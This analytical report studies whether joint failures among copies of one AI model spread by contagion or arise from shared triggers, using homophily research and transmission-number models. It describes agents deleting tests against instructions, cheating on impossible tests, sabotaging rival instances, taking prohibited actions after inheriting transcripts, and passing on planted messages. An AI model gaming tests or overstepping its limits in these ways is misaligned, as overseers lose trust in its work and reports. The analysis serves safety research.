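# Shared weights as a common susceptibility: contagion and common cause among copies of one AI model

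## Copies of a model and two explanations of a joint failure

An AI company usually runs thousands of copies of a model at once, each working for a different user or on a different task, and occasionally many of them misbehave together. The two standard explanations are that the misbehavior spread from copy to copy, as a cold spreads between people, or that something outside the copies affected each one separately, as a batch of contaminated green onions sickens the patrons of one restaurant. Real cases have occurred since the summer of 2026. In one, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents, nearly all copies of a single OpenAI model, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such cases are hard to explain because copies of one model are far more alike than any two people, and this similarity makes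 both explanations more plausible.

In a hypothetical case, a software firm runs 1,000 coding agents on one model. A coding agent is a model that reads files, writes code and runs programs with little supervision. Each agent has its own copy of the same project and its own feature to add, and it has to pass the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The firm has told every agent to leave the tests alone, but by evening 300 agents have each deleted a test.

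In one version of the story, the test contradicts the project's written specification, so no correct code can pass it. All 1,000 agents run into this test. They cannot communicate, and 300 of them each delete it.

In the other version, the test is sound but hard to pass, and the agents share a folder for notes. One agent fails the test several times, deletes it, and leaves a note recommending that the others do the same. The other 999 read the note, and 299 of them delete the test. Without the note, those 299 would have kept it.

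The misdeed is a familiar worry. ImpossibleBench is a collection of coding tasks whose tests nobody can pass honestly. Its abstract, quoted in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), gives the example of an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

### What the copies share and where they differ

Training a model means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called its *weights*, until the model's outputs are good enough. The weights stay fixed after training, and every copy of the model has the same ones. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in remarks that Willison (2024) reposted that the model file never changes and that every part of the serving system loads the same file.

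An *instance* is one running copy, with its own task and its own *context*, meaning everything in front of it when it acts: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results its tools have returned, and messages from people or other instances. Working does not change an instance's weights, so anything that passes between running copies has to pass through context. When one of the 1,000 agents reads the note, for example, the note enters its context, but its weights remain identical to those of an agent that never opened the folder.

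Instances can also behave differently by chance. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones, in a process called *sampling*. Each chosen token is added to the context for the next step, so one unlikely choice early on can lead to very different outputs from two instances that began with identical contexts. This is how 300 agents can delete a test while 700 keep it, even if all 1,000 started with nearly the same context.

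*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026), which reports experiments with groups of agents, lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: the context, the underlying model, and the scaffolding, which is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions. (The 1,000 agents in the example all have the same scaffolding, so it can be ignored there.) When 30 agents on one model started at the same time to build a game, 18 of them opened a new line of work in the code under exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents that start together have little time to copy one another, so the match more likely came from the same weights responding to the same prompt.

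Identical weights do not guarantee that copies will cooperate. Anthropic's researchers also had three instances of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and at first unaware of the others. The instances mistook each other for saboteurs and responded with sabotage, disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes. One difference in their instructions was enough to make them opponents, although they fought in similar ways.

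### Trigger and susceptibility

A *trigger* is the input that causes an instance that is disposed to misbehave to do so. If the test is broken, the test is the trigger, but if it is sound, the note is the trigger for 299 of the agents. *Susceptibility* is the chance that an instance misbehaves when it receives a given input. Weights and context together determine that chance, and whether the instance misbehaves in a particular run then depends on sampling.

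If the agents' susceptibility to the broken test is 0.3 and 1,000 of them meet it independently, the expected number of deletions is 1,000 × 0.3 = 300. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so most repetitions of the day would end with between 270 and 330 deletions. If their susceptibility to the note is also 0.3, one agent that deletes the test unprompted would lead about 300 of the 999 agents that read its note to do the same. These numbers are contrived to make the totals match, but they show that the firm cannot determine which explanation is true from the number of deletions alone. Susceptibility also varies with the input. The same agents might have a 0.3 chance of deleting a broken test, a 0.3 chance after reading a note, and a 0.001 chance when a test is merely hard. At 0.001, about one agent in 1,000 would delete the test unprompted.

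In *contagion*, one instance's output is a trigger for another instance. A *shared trigger* comes from outside the instances and reaches several of them separately. In this report, "common cause" means a shared trigger unless otherwise noted. The 299 followers all read one note, so in a loose sense they had a common source, but this is contagion because an instance wrote the note. If an employee of the firm had left the same words in the same folder, the note would have been a shared trigger. A *seed* is an instance that misbehaves without another instance having set it off. There are 300 seeds in the case of the broken test and one in the story with the note.

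Others have made a similar distinction. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates "agent-agent spread" from "environment-agent spread", in which a feature of a shared environment, such as a codebase where many agents work, makes them misbehave. Epidemiologists have used the distinction for far longer. The US CDC's course *Introduction to Epidemiology* contrasts common-source outbreaks, in which everyone is exposed to the same source, with propagated outbreaks, in which people infect each other. It also describes mixed outbreaks, such as one in 1988 in which *Shigella* bacteria spread from a common source among 3,000 women at a music festival, and those who went home ill infected others over the following weeks.

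### Would other weights have behaved better?

One experiment closely matches the case of the broken test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test required the checker to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted only when all tests passed. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or added a special case to its program to satisfy the false test. Each run had its own sealed container with no network access, which ruled out contagion.

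Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. All five had the same tasks and instructions, so the different rates are due to differences between the models.

Context mattered too. Ozer and Nti later added a single sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with that sentence, including two further models that had cheated in 69% and 100% of runs without it. Neither a threat of shutdown nor a notice that a human auditor would review every change had an effect that survived correction for multiple testing. The researchers could not have found the susceptibility by asking GPT-5.6, which had never endorsed a shortcut when they merely described such dilemmas to it.

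The evidence for the explanation involving the note is less direct. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes and make similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. This indicates that weights affect how far an agent goes along with what its peers tell it, but the evidence is only suggestive because believing a false report is not the same as following bad advice.

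So under either explanation, a different model might have left the test alone. That makes the weights a *standing condition*, a factor that is present throughout and without which no trigger would work, like oxygen in a house fire. The deletions required susceptible weights but not these exact ones, since several of the models that Ozer and Nti tested would probably have served as well. The weights alone don't explain why 300 agents deleted the test while 700 kept it, since all 1,000 share them. Nor do they explain the timing, since the agents had the same weights the day before, when nobody deleted anything. They do help explain why a broken test or a note was enough to trigger the deletions. Engineers who study joint failures in nuclear plants similarly distinguish the cause of a failure from a coupling factor, such as a common design, that exposes several components to that cause.

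### A common susceptibility, and two questions

The thesis is that shared weights make copies of a model susceptible to the same influences, whether they fail together through common cause or contagion. In the case of common cause, a broken test that can tempt one copy can also tempt the others. In the case of contagion, one copy writes down a reason for deletion that it finds persuasive, and the others may well be persuaded when they read it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists both among the risks of similar agents, which can respond in step to common information and spread shared errors through a network.

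*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports how often paired agents failed together. When both agents received the task separately and saw none of each other's output, two instances of one model still tended to fail on the same occasions, so a second instance added almost no independent evidence. When one agent handed its work to the other, errors could also spread through the handoff, and the experiments are not presented as separating this contagion from the common cause. Agents from different vendors also failed together, and even in the weakest association found, the odds of one agent failing were about 18.5 times higher when the other had failed. Some tasks are presumably hard for every model, so shared weights need not be the only common susceptibility.

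If the thesis holds, evidence that the copies are alike makes both contagion and common cause more believable, even though choosing between them assumes that evidence for one counts against the other. Researchers who study friendship have a related problem with homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. In the two stories as told, the firm could still find the right explanation by checking whether there was a folder and what was in it. The choice becomes less clear when an agent has encountered both the broken test and a note.

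The other question is how to describe a failure that involves both contagion and a common cause, and how to divide it between them. In a case that combines the broken test and the folder, a hundred agents delete the test on their own, and some of them leave notes. Another 200 have already encountered the broken test and kept it, and they delete it only after reading a note. Contagion clearly contributed to those 200 deletions. The test did too, if the note would not have persuaded an agent whose tests all passed. The shared weights contributed to all 300. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to say that contagion was responsible for two thirds of the outcome.

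The firm has to decide what to fix. Closing the folder stops only contagion. It would have cut the deletions from 300 to one if the note was the only trigger, but there was no folder to close in the case where the agents met a broken test in isolation. In the mixed story, closing the folder prevents 200 deletions but not the other 100. Removing the trigger stops only new seeds. If the firm repairs the broken test at noon, its failure will not lead any more agents to delete it, but the next agent can still read the morning's notes in the folder.

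Changing the model can affect both contagion and common cause, because both depend on the weights. Anderson therefore argues that a model monitoring other agents for misbehaviour should always be a different model from theirs, ideally from a different family. But a replacement could resist broken tests and still trust notes too readily, so the firm would have to try it against both.

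## Homophily in social networks and how far shared weights resemble it

Friends tend to behave alike, both because they influence each other and because similar people become friends in the first place, which is called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers generally cannot distinguish the two using records of who is friends with whom and who did what and when. A fleet of copies of one model is a weaker analogy than the copies' extreme similarity suggests, because the illusion of influence that Shalizi and Thomas described depends on a trait that some people have and others lack, and all the copies have the same weights.

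### The obesity study

Shalizi and Thomas were responding to a 2007 study in which Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity spreads between friends. The data came from the Framingham Heart Study, which has examined residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 and later enrolled their children. Its staff kept handwritten lists of each participant's relatives and at least one close friend to trace people who moved away. Christakis and Fowler used these lists to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people over 32 years, as they recount in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011).

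A participant's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if someone they had named as a friend became obese. It was 171% higher if the two had named each other, but just 13% higher if only the friend had named the participant.

To rule out homophily, Christakis and Fowler controlled for whether the friend had already been obese at the previous examination. To rule out shared surroundings, they pointed to the gap between 57% and 13%. A new fast-food restaurant should affect two friends equally, whichever of them named the other, whereas people may well imitate a friend they look up to more than one who looks up to them. They also found that obesity was about as strongly associated between friends who lived hundreds of miles apart as between friends who lived next door.

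Lyons (2010) rejected these arguments in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*. The 95% confidence interval for the 57% estimate ran from 6% to 123%, and Lyons put the interval for the 13% estimate at −28% to 68%. Each estimate falls inside the other's interval, so the gap may be due to chance. Even a real gap could arise without influence. If everyone names the person most like themselves, the friend a participant names is the closest match available, while someone who names the participant may be much less similar. Participants will then resemble the friends they named more closely than the people who named them. Lyons thought the long-distance friendships also suggested homophily.

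Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher ran a similar regression on American teenagers and found that acne, headaches and height seemed to spread as well, which they took as a sign that the method was faulty. Christakis and Fowler replied that the results for acne and headaches missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also cited a sensitivity analysis by Tyler VanderWeele, who calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for each finding. Under certain assumptions, the results for obesity and quitting smoking were reasonably robust, those for happiness and loneliness were less so, and those for acne, headaches and height were not robust at all. This gives some support to the obesity finding, though a strong enough hidden factor could still overturn it.

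### How friendship links hidden traits

Shalizi and Thomas start with the parents' question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend Joey did. They list six reasons why a boy named Ian might jump too. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, or Joey may have infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. They may be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they met in a club for thrill-seekers, or because they both love roller coasters, which comes from an unrecorded taste for thrills. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it collapses. In the terms used here for AI agents, Joey's example is contagion and the collapsing bridge is a shared trigger. Shalizi and Thomas call the unrecorded taste for thrills latent homophily, and it causes most of the difficulty in telling these explanations apart.

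This problem is a form of confounding. Ogburn (2017) explains in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* that a *confounder* affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and so creates an association that a careless analyst could mistake for causation.

Shalizi and Thomas present their argument as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. Each person has a lasting hidden trait. Arrows run from that trait to the person's behaviour at every point in time, and from both people's traits to their friendship. Each person's past behaviour also affects their later behaviour. Contagion would be one more arrow, from Joey's past behaviour to Ian's present behaviour.

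Even without that last arrow, Joey's jump predicts Ian's. The jump is evidence that Joey is a thrill-seeker. Since the two are friends, it is also evidence that Ian is one, and thrill-seekers are more likely to jump.

In an invented example, half of all people are thrill-seekers, who jump with probability 0.4, and the rest jump with probability 0.1. People befriend only their own kind, and nobody influences anybody. If Joey jumps, the chance that he is a thrill-seeker is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8, and his friend Ian has the same chance of being one. Ian's chance of jumping is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. If Joey stays on the bridge, the same calculation gives 0.22. Ian is about 55% more likely to jump if Joey jumps than if Joey stays, even though Joey's jump has no effect on him. If the two were picked at random instead, Ian's chance would be 0.25 in either case.

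So the link between the two traits comes from looking only at friends. Friendship is a *collider*, a common effect of two causes, and selecting cases by a common effect creates an association between its causes. Every analysis of pairs of friends selects cases this way. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, therefore call a social network "a machine for creating selection bias", a phrase they credit to Ben Hansen.

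Shalizi and Thomas show that the false association remains even if the analyst also controls for Ian's earlier behaviour or adds a third person. Ogburn gives an example of why controlling for earlier behaviour is not enough. Pat and Lee, two students who used to be competitive runners, become friends in September because both have recently been injured. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee gains weight more slowly over the year. The injuries caused both the friendship and the later weight gains, but an analyst could not infer them from the September weights. The confounding disappears only if the recorded traits capture everything in the hidden trait that affects behaviour, or everything in it that affects friendship.

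### Simulations of false influence

Shalizi and Thomas also simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody else. Each person had a hidden trait, a random number between 0 and 1, and people with similar numbers were more likely to be acquainted. Everyone named one acquaintance as a friend, with some preference for people whose numbers were near the middle of the range. Each person also had a visible score, which rose faster in people with higher hidden numbers. Shalizi and Thomas then used a regression like the one in the obesity study to predict people's latest scores from their own previous scores and their friends' earlier ones.

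Shalizi and Thomas repeated the simulation 5,000 times. The average coefficient for the apparent influence of a named friend was 0.0257, compared with 0.0019 in the other direction. In about 77% of the runs, the difference had the sign that Christakis and Fowler had taken as evidence of influence. They had not tuned the simulation to make the effect large. The simulation proves that homophily alone can produce the pattern, but it doesn't measure how much of the 57% came from homophily.

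Christakis and Fowler objected that the simulated pattern arises only if people who are named as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait from those who name them, and if the trait's relation to behaviour varies across its range. They doubted that real networks meet both conditions to any great extent. They also cited simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends by an unobserved characteristic. A regression like Christakis and Fowler's still detected influence in those simulations with few errors.

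A different simulation by Shalizi and Thomas produced the opposite illusion. People had one of two fixed traits and mostly knew others with the same trait. Everyone picked one of two colours by coin toss, and then, one at a time, people almost always copied the colour of a random neighbour. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, but copying made each cluster of acquaintances more uniform in colour. Because the clusters matched the traits, a regression found a significant association between trait and colour, which even changed sign within a single run. Contagion within groups can therefore be mistaken for an effect of whatever the members of each group have in common.

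### Attempts at a remedy

The simplest remedy would be to record every trait that matters, which Shalizi and Thomas call "Utopian". In one of several others they sketch, a researcher ignores friendships, splits the population at random into two halves, and tries to predict one half's behaviour from the other half's behaviour one step earlier, repeating this over many splits. Because the split does not depend on who is friends with whom, it does not link the hidden traits.

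Uppala and Desmarais (2023), in *Contagion, Confounding, and Causality*, tried this test on simulated data. With fewer than ten time steps, it gave too many false alarms and often missed real contagion. With long series, it became reliable, and homophily alone did not produce a false alarm. They then ran it on changes in the democracy scores of 118 countries between 1969 and 2018 and found evidence that democracy spreads. The test cannot measure how strong the contagion is or identify the links through which it travels.

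Shalizi and Thomas also proposed calculating limits on the strength of contagion instead of a single estimate. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2012) later demonstrated a general method for finding a lower limit. Another proposal was to infer hidden traits from the network itself, since people in a tight cluster of friends are probably similar. Shalizi and McFowland proved that this can work in large networks, but only if the network formed exactly according to one of two standard models and the researcher knows which one.

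Some of the original analyses may also be worth more than Lyons allowed. VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2012), in *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests of no Contagion*, showed that methods like Christakis and Fowler's can, in some settings, still validly test the hypothesis that there is no contagion, provided the researcher uses the friend's state from one period further back. If there is no contagion, this effectively removes two of the faults Lyons had found, an inconsistency in the model and the statistical dependence between people in a network. The estimated size of the effect may still be wrong, so a researcher could reject "no contagion" without believing the 57%. The extra delay also doesn't remove the problem of hidden traits, which the researcher still has to rule out on other grounds. In a published comment, Shalizi (2012) welcomed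 the paper as a corrective to Lyons's more extreme statements but thought it also went too far in places.

An experiment avoids much of this problem. *Social Networks and Causal Inference* (VanderWeele and An, 2013) describes studies of college roommates paired at random, so similarity could not explain who lived together. Shared surroundings could still explain some of the results, since two roommates on a noisy street may both get poor grades. Michael Kremer and Dan Levy got around this by using what students drank in the year before college to predict how much their roommates drank later. Surroundings the roommates shared at college could not have affected the earlier drinking.

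Shalizi accepts that social influence exists but questions the evidence for it. *Knights, Muddy Boots, and Contagion* (Shalizi, 2011) gives accents as an example of influence. Neighbours raised in Pittsburgh say "yard" differently from friends in Cambridge, and the drinking water does not explain the difference. In *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, a notebook last updated in April 2025, Shalizi is still convinced that influence exists, and equally convinced that most studies of social influence provide no information about it.

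### When everyone has the same trait

If everyone in the bridge example is a thrill-seeker, Ian jumps with probability 0.4 whether or not Joey does. The false sign of influence disappears because we already know Ian is a thrill-seeker without seeing Joey jump.

The same goes for the 1,000 coding agents on one model. When one of them deletes a test, the firm learns that their common weights permit this, and it should expect more deletions throughout the fleet. But it should expect them equally from agents that share a folder with that agent and from agents that don't. A researcher would take a difference between linked and unlinked agents for contagion, but identical weights cannot create one. The weights are therefore not a confounder within a fleet that runs on one model, because a confounder has to vary.

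In a fleet with two models, the weights vary between agents, so homophily becomes possible again. Copies of the same model may look for notes in the same place, much as many of Anthropic's game-building agents chose the same name. If one of the two models is also more inclined to delete tests, deletions will cluster by folder even if nobody has written a note about them. The firm can control for this more easily than a sociologist could, because it knows which model each agent runs on and can compare agents within each model without knowing how susceptible either model is.

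Links between agents also form differently from friendships. People choose their friends partly for the traits that drive their behaviour, whereas an agent usually reads another agent's notes because an engineer has given both access to the same folder. The weights may make every copy quick to check shared folders, which would increase the number of links throughout the fleet, but they cannot explain why one copy reads a particular note and another never sees it.

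### Confounding through context

Confounding returns because the agents' contexts differ. Suppose that half of the 1,000 agents work on a payment system, where one test contradicts the specification, and half on a search page, where all the tests are sound. Each half has its own folder for notes, and no agent writes about deleting tests. Each payment agent deletes the broken test with probability 0.3, and each search agent deletes a test with probability 0.001.

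Suppose two agents share a folder. If one has deleted a test, the chance that the other has too is about 30%, compared with about 12% if the first has not. Someone who knew only which agents shared a folder would conclude that deletions spread through folders. The task plays the same role here as Ian's taste for thrills, because it determines both which folder an agent reads and which tests it encounters.

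Whether to call this homophily or shared surroundings is partly a matter of taste. Ogburn makes the same point about two students who become friends because they live in the same neighbourhood, and who both gain weight because fast-food restaurants there have replaced the grocery store and the gym. Tasks may tie agents together even more closely when those with identical tasks form teams, as some did in the OpenAI incidents of 2026.

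The firm can remove the illusion by comparing agents within a task. Among the payment agents alone, the chance of a deletion is 30% whatever the other agent did. But the task is only one part of an agent's context. Two payment agents may open different files in a different order, and after a few hours their contexts may share little beyond their instructions.

Still, the firm is better placed than anyone who studies friendship, because an agent has no hidden traits beyond its weights and context, and software can record the context in full. The remedy that Shalizi and Thomas called Utopian is therefore at least conceivable for agents. The firm would still have to work out which parts of a very long record made a difference, which may be difficult even if the record is complete.

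Contagion can also be mistaken for a common cause. If all the payment system's tests are sound, but a single note recommending deletion circulates in its folder, the deletions will cluster among the payment agents. The firm may then spend a day looking for a broken test that does not exist. The simulation with the colours has the same structure, with traits where this example has tasks.

Methods designed for homophily can still mistake shared triggers for contagion. Uppala and Desmarais also simulated shocks that hit everyone at once, and the method with random halves did not mistake these for contagion. But they drew a new shock at every time step, and a real trigger can last longer. If someone broke a test at nine and repaired it at noon, deletions would rise in both halves of the fleet for three hours. Deletions in one half at ten would then help predict deletions in the other half at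 eleven, even if no agent had read another's notes.

*SPREAD, a framework and open-source R toolbox to quantify behavioural contagion* (2026) has a similar limit. It checks its method on artificial groups made up of individuals from different real groups, who never interacted, so the method should find no contagion. With copies of one model, this check would catch any false signal that came from the weights alone, since the members of an artificial group would still share them. But it would miss one that came from a broken test that only one of the real groups had encountered.

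Agents are much easier to assign at random than students. Assigning them to folders at random breaks the connection between task and folder, but agents in one folder could still meet the same trigger, such as a misleading file left by an employee. To get around this, the firm could borrow Kremer and Levy's idea and give the broken test to some agents before assigning the folders. If agents whose own tests are sound then delete more tests when they share a folder with agents that received the broken one, those agents have influenced them.

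### Similarity that strengthens real contagion

So far, similarity has mattered as a confounder, which can look like contagion. It can also be an *effect modifier*, a factor that makes a real effect stronger or weaker. Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, found an example among about 1.1 million runners followed for five years. They used the weather to separate influence from similarity. If rain keeps a runner at home and a friend in a dry city also runs less that day, the friends' similarity does not explain the timing.

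Exercise was contagious between friends, but how contagious depended on who the friends were. Less active runners influenced more active ones, but not the reverse. Both men and women influenced men, while only women influenced other women. How two people compare can therefore change how strongly one affects the other, but greater similarity does not always mean greater influence.

Homophily can also help contagion by shaping who is linked to whom. According to earlier research cited in *Measuring the communicative constitution of organization as network formation* (2024), an innovation can take root in a group of like-minded people and then spread more robustly than it otherwise would. This can happen even if similarity doesn't make people more persuasive to each other.

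The thesis requires shared weights to act as an effect modifier. When one agent's note leads another to delete a test, the contagion is real, and according to the thesis, shared weights made it more likely. If the firm closed the folders, the weights would have no contagion to strengthen, but the false association among the payment agents would remain. The weights also modify the effect of a shared trigger, as the different rates of cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment showed.

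The analogy with friendship therefore partly holds. Among copies as among friends, similar behaviour in linked individuals is poor evidence that one influenced the other, and whatever determines the links may also determine the behaviour. For copies, though, context is the factor that can determine both. The weights are a known constant that can make every agent responsive both to outside triggers and to other agents' messages. Saying that shared weights "confound" contagion and common cause would therefore confuse the role of the weights with that of context.

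The claim about messages is also ambiguous. A model's weights may make it trust any note, whoever wrote it, in which case every copy in a fleet is equally vulnerable. Or an agent may find a note more convincing because a copy of itself wrote it. Researchers cannot tell which is true by studying a fleet that runs on one model, since every writer and reader in it has the same weights. They would have to show the same note to several models, and show one model notes from several models.

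## How one set of weights makes both routes possible

A small formal model can show how the same weights leave agents open both to outside triggers and to each other, whether they follow any note or mainly those from their own copies. Let W be a model's weights, and S(W) the set of contexts in which a model with those weights misbehaves. Sampling makes the outcome partly random, so the set needs a cut-off. Suppose a context belongs to S(W) if an instance in that context has at least a 1% chance of misbehaving. For the 1,000 coding agents, a context that includes the broken test is in the set because the chance of a deletion is 30%, while a context with a test that is merely hard is outside it because the chance is 0.1%.

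A working agent's context usually lies outside S(W), and the agent becomes likely to misbehave when an input moves its context into that set. A shared trigger comes from outside the group of agents and moves many of their contexts into S(W). In contagion, the input comes from an agent that has already misbehaved. The weights determine which inputs are dangerous in both cases, but in contagion they also help determine what the misbehaving agent writes.

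### How far one input can move an agent

A single addition to the context can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested this with 20 administrative and technical tasks, such as handling refunds or releasing software, in which an agent could take one specific prohibited action. Four models took that action in 0–5% of runs when given a legitimate version of the task. The same models took it in 40–95% of runs when given a transcript in which an earlier agent had inspected the situation and was about to take the prohibited action, followed by the instruction "Continue".

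DeepSeek V4 Flash took the prohibited action in 40% of runs when the researchers just asked for it, and in 85% when it inherited a transcript of the half-finished work. The transcript therefore did more than convey a harmful request. But when the researchers cut it off after about a quarter, a half or three quarters of its length, the model never took the action in 60 runs. So the edge of S(W) can be sharp, and here it seems to have mattered that the full transcript ended with the prohibited action ready to execute. The 60 runs are not evidence of good judgment, though, because the model never completed the task safely. It either ran out of time or left the matter unresolved.

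Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the baseline is imprecise. Wu and colleagues point out that no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

### What each route requires

If S(W) is empty, neither route is possible, because no test or note can raise an agent's chance of misbehaving even to 1%. Only scattered accidents remain. In practice, a firm can hope to empty the set for one kind of misbehaviour and one kind of task. Ozer and Nti came close by adding one sentence to their agents' instructions.

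If S(W) is not empty, a suitable outside input could cause a joint failure in some contexts. Contagion also requires a misbehaving agent to produce such an input and the input to reach another agent. A model may be vulnerable to text that it never writes. Suppose the coding agents delete any test when they read a message, apparently from the lead engineer, approving the deletion, but never forge such approvals themselves. A malicious employee could then use one message to make the whole fleet delete tests, but no agent could make another agent do so in this way.

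The transcripts in Wu and colleagues' experiment resemble that forged approval. The researchers produced them with a version of the model Qwen with weakened refusals, because they could not collect natural failures on demand. GLM-5.3 took the prohibited action in 55% of runs after reading such a transcript, but in none of its 20 runs on the legitimate tasks. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 is susceptible to this text, but not that it would ever write anything like it.

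For a failure to travel more than one step, an agent that acts on a message must also pass it on. Livestock researchers similarly distinguish an animal's susceptibility, which is how readily it catches a disease, from its infectivity, which is how readily it transmits the disease once infected. *Enhancing genetic disease control by selecting for lower host infectivity and susceptibility* notes that breeders have long selected for lower susceptibility but not yet for lower infectivity. A model's weights influence both how readily its copies act on a message and how readily they pass it on.

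In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that passing an idea on can be harder than adopting it. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to promote, such as protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Ideas that spread when this agent could message all the others often failed to spread when it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the rest. Similarly, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports an experiment in which assistants exchanged documents, some of which carried a planted message. Assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the message's goal 69% of the time when they read an affected document, but often left it out of the documents they wrote afterwards. About half of the surviving chains of transmission died out every two steps.

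Both routes can also affect models with different weights. If a second model has weights V, S(W) and S(V) may overlap, and an input that moves a context into both sets can affect both models. The text from the modified Qwen worked on models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, and on one that its provider labelled GPT-5.5. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a related overlap in teams where one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it. The reviews reduced security flaws overall but made some flaws more common. Teams that combined models from different families had the same problem, because the models often overlooked the same things.

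Identical weights don't guarantee contagion either. The reader's context may be too far from S(W) for the note to make a difference. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with no task of their own adopted ideas more readily, and that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune. So two copies of one model can respond very differently to the same message.

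### The transmission number

Whether a failure grows depends on the *transmission number*, R, the average number of further agents that one misbehaving agent causes to misbehave. In the simplest case, R is the number of agents its output reaches multiplied by the chance that each acts on it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. As *A unifying theory for genetic epidemiological analysis of binary disease data* explains, they try to bring it below one, because a disease tends to die out when each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average.

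The number of agents a note reaches can matter as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose the firm closes the shared folder and has each agent send its notes to 10 others at random. When an agent deletes a test, it recommends the same in a note, and a copy that reads the note acts on it with probability 0.15. R is then 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, so one deletion leads on average to 1.5 more, those lead to 2.25, and the fifth round brings about 7.6. In the original story, with the shared folder, the first agent's note reached 999 others, and 299 of them acted on it.

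R is an average, so a failure with R above one may still die out by chance. The chance that none of the 10 readers acts on the first note is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Other chains begin and then stop, so in total about 37% of seeds lead to nothing large. In the other 63% of cases, the failure grows until most notes reach agents that have already deleted a test. If every note gives an agent an independent 15% chance of acting, this happens after about 58% of the fleet has deleted a test.

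A rare failure can become common this way. If each agent has a 0.001 chance of deleting a hard test without encouragement, the chance of at least one seed among 1,000 agents is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Since about 63% of seeds take off, the firm would see more than half its fleet delete tests on about 47% of days. It would almost never see the failure when testing a single agent. Wu and colleagues make the same point in their model, where the rate of seeds and the transmission number are separate. Training that makes seeds rarer delays the first failure but need not lower R.

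In their model, R for a fleet of copies is the number of handovers an agent makes before somebody stops it or it corrects itself, multiplied by the chance that a recipient continues the misbehaviour. If the firm stops each misbehaving agent after five handovers, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75. But stopping the agent doesn't remove its notes from other agents' contexts. Ganesh and colleagues found similar persistence in teams that assessed job applicants. When they instructed one agent to score applicants according to stereotypes, the bias spread to the others and remained after they removed that agent.

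Wu and colleagues' experiment covered a single handover, so they didn't measure R. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports R for groups of 30 assistants, all on one model, whose users exchanged documents. Assistants affected early passed the planted message to an average of between 1.3 and 2.1 others each. As in the calculation, R fell below one when few unaffected assistants remained. These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary notes, because the attackers had designed the message to spread and provided outside help to keep it intact.

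The spread was also uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% affected nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one group, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps. A firm that saw a similar pattern among its agents could achieve more by checking its most widely read notes than by checking every agent equally.

### Fleets with two models

Suppose the firm replaces half of the 1,000 agents with agents on a different model. Each agent acts on a note from an agent on the same model with probability 0.15 and on a note from an agent on the other model with probability 0.02. A note now reaches an average of five agents on each model, so R = 5 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.85. The failure dies out, and one seed leads to about 1 / (1 − 0.85) = 6.7 deletions in total, including its own.

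Suppose this example also has a shared trigger: 20 of the agents encounter the broken test, which leads a copy of the first model to delete a test with probability 0.3 and doesn't affect the second model. If the first model's share of the fleet is p, the broken test causes 20 × 0.3p = 6p deletions on average, which is six if all the agents are copies of the first model and three if half are. Each copy that deletes a test then sets off an average of 10 × (0.15p + 0.02(1 − p)) = 0.2 + 1.3p other agents. Both the number of initial deletions and the number of agents that each copy sets off therefore increase with p.

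| Fleet of 1,000 agents | Deletions caused directly by the broken test | R | Typical total, including contagion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
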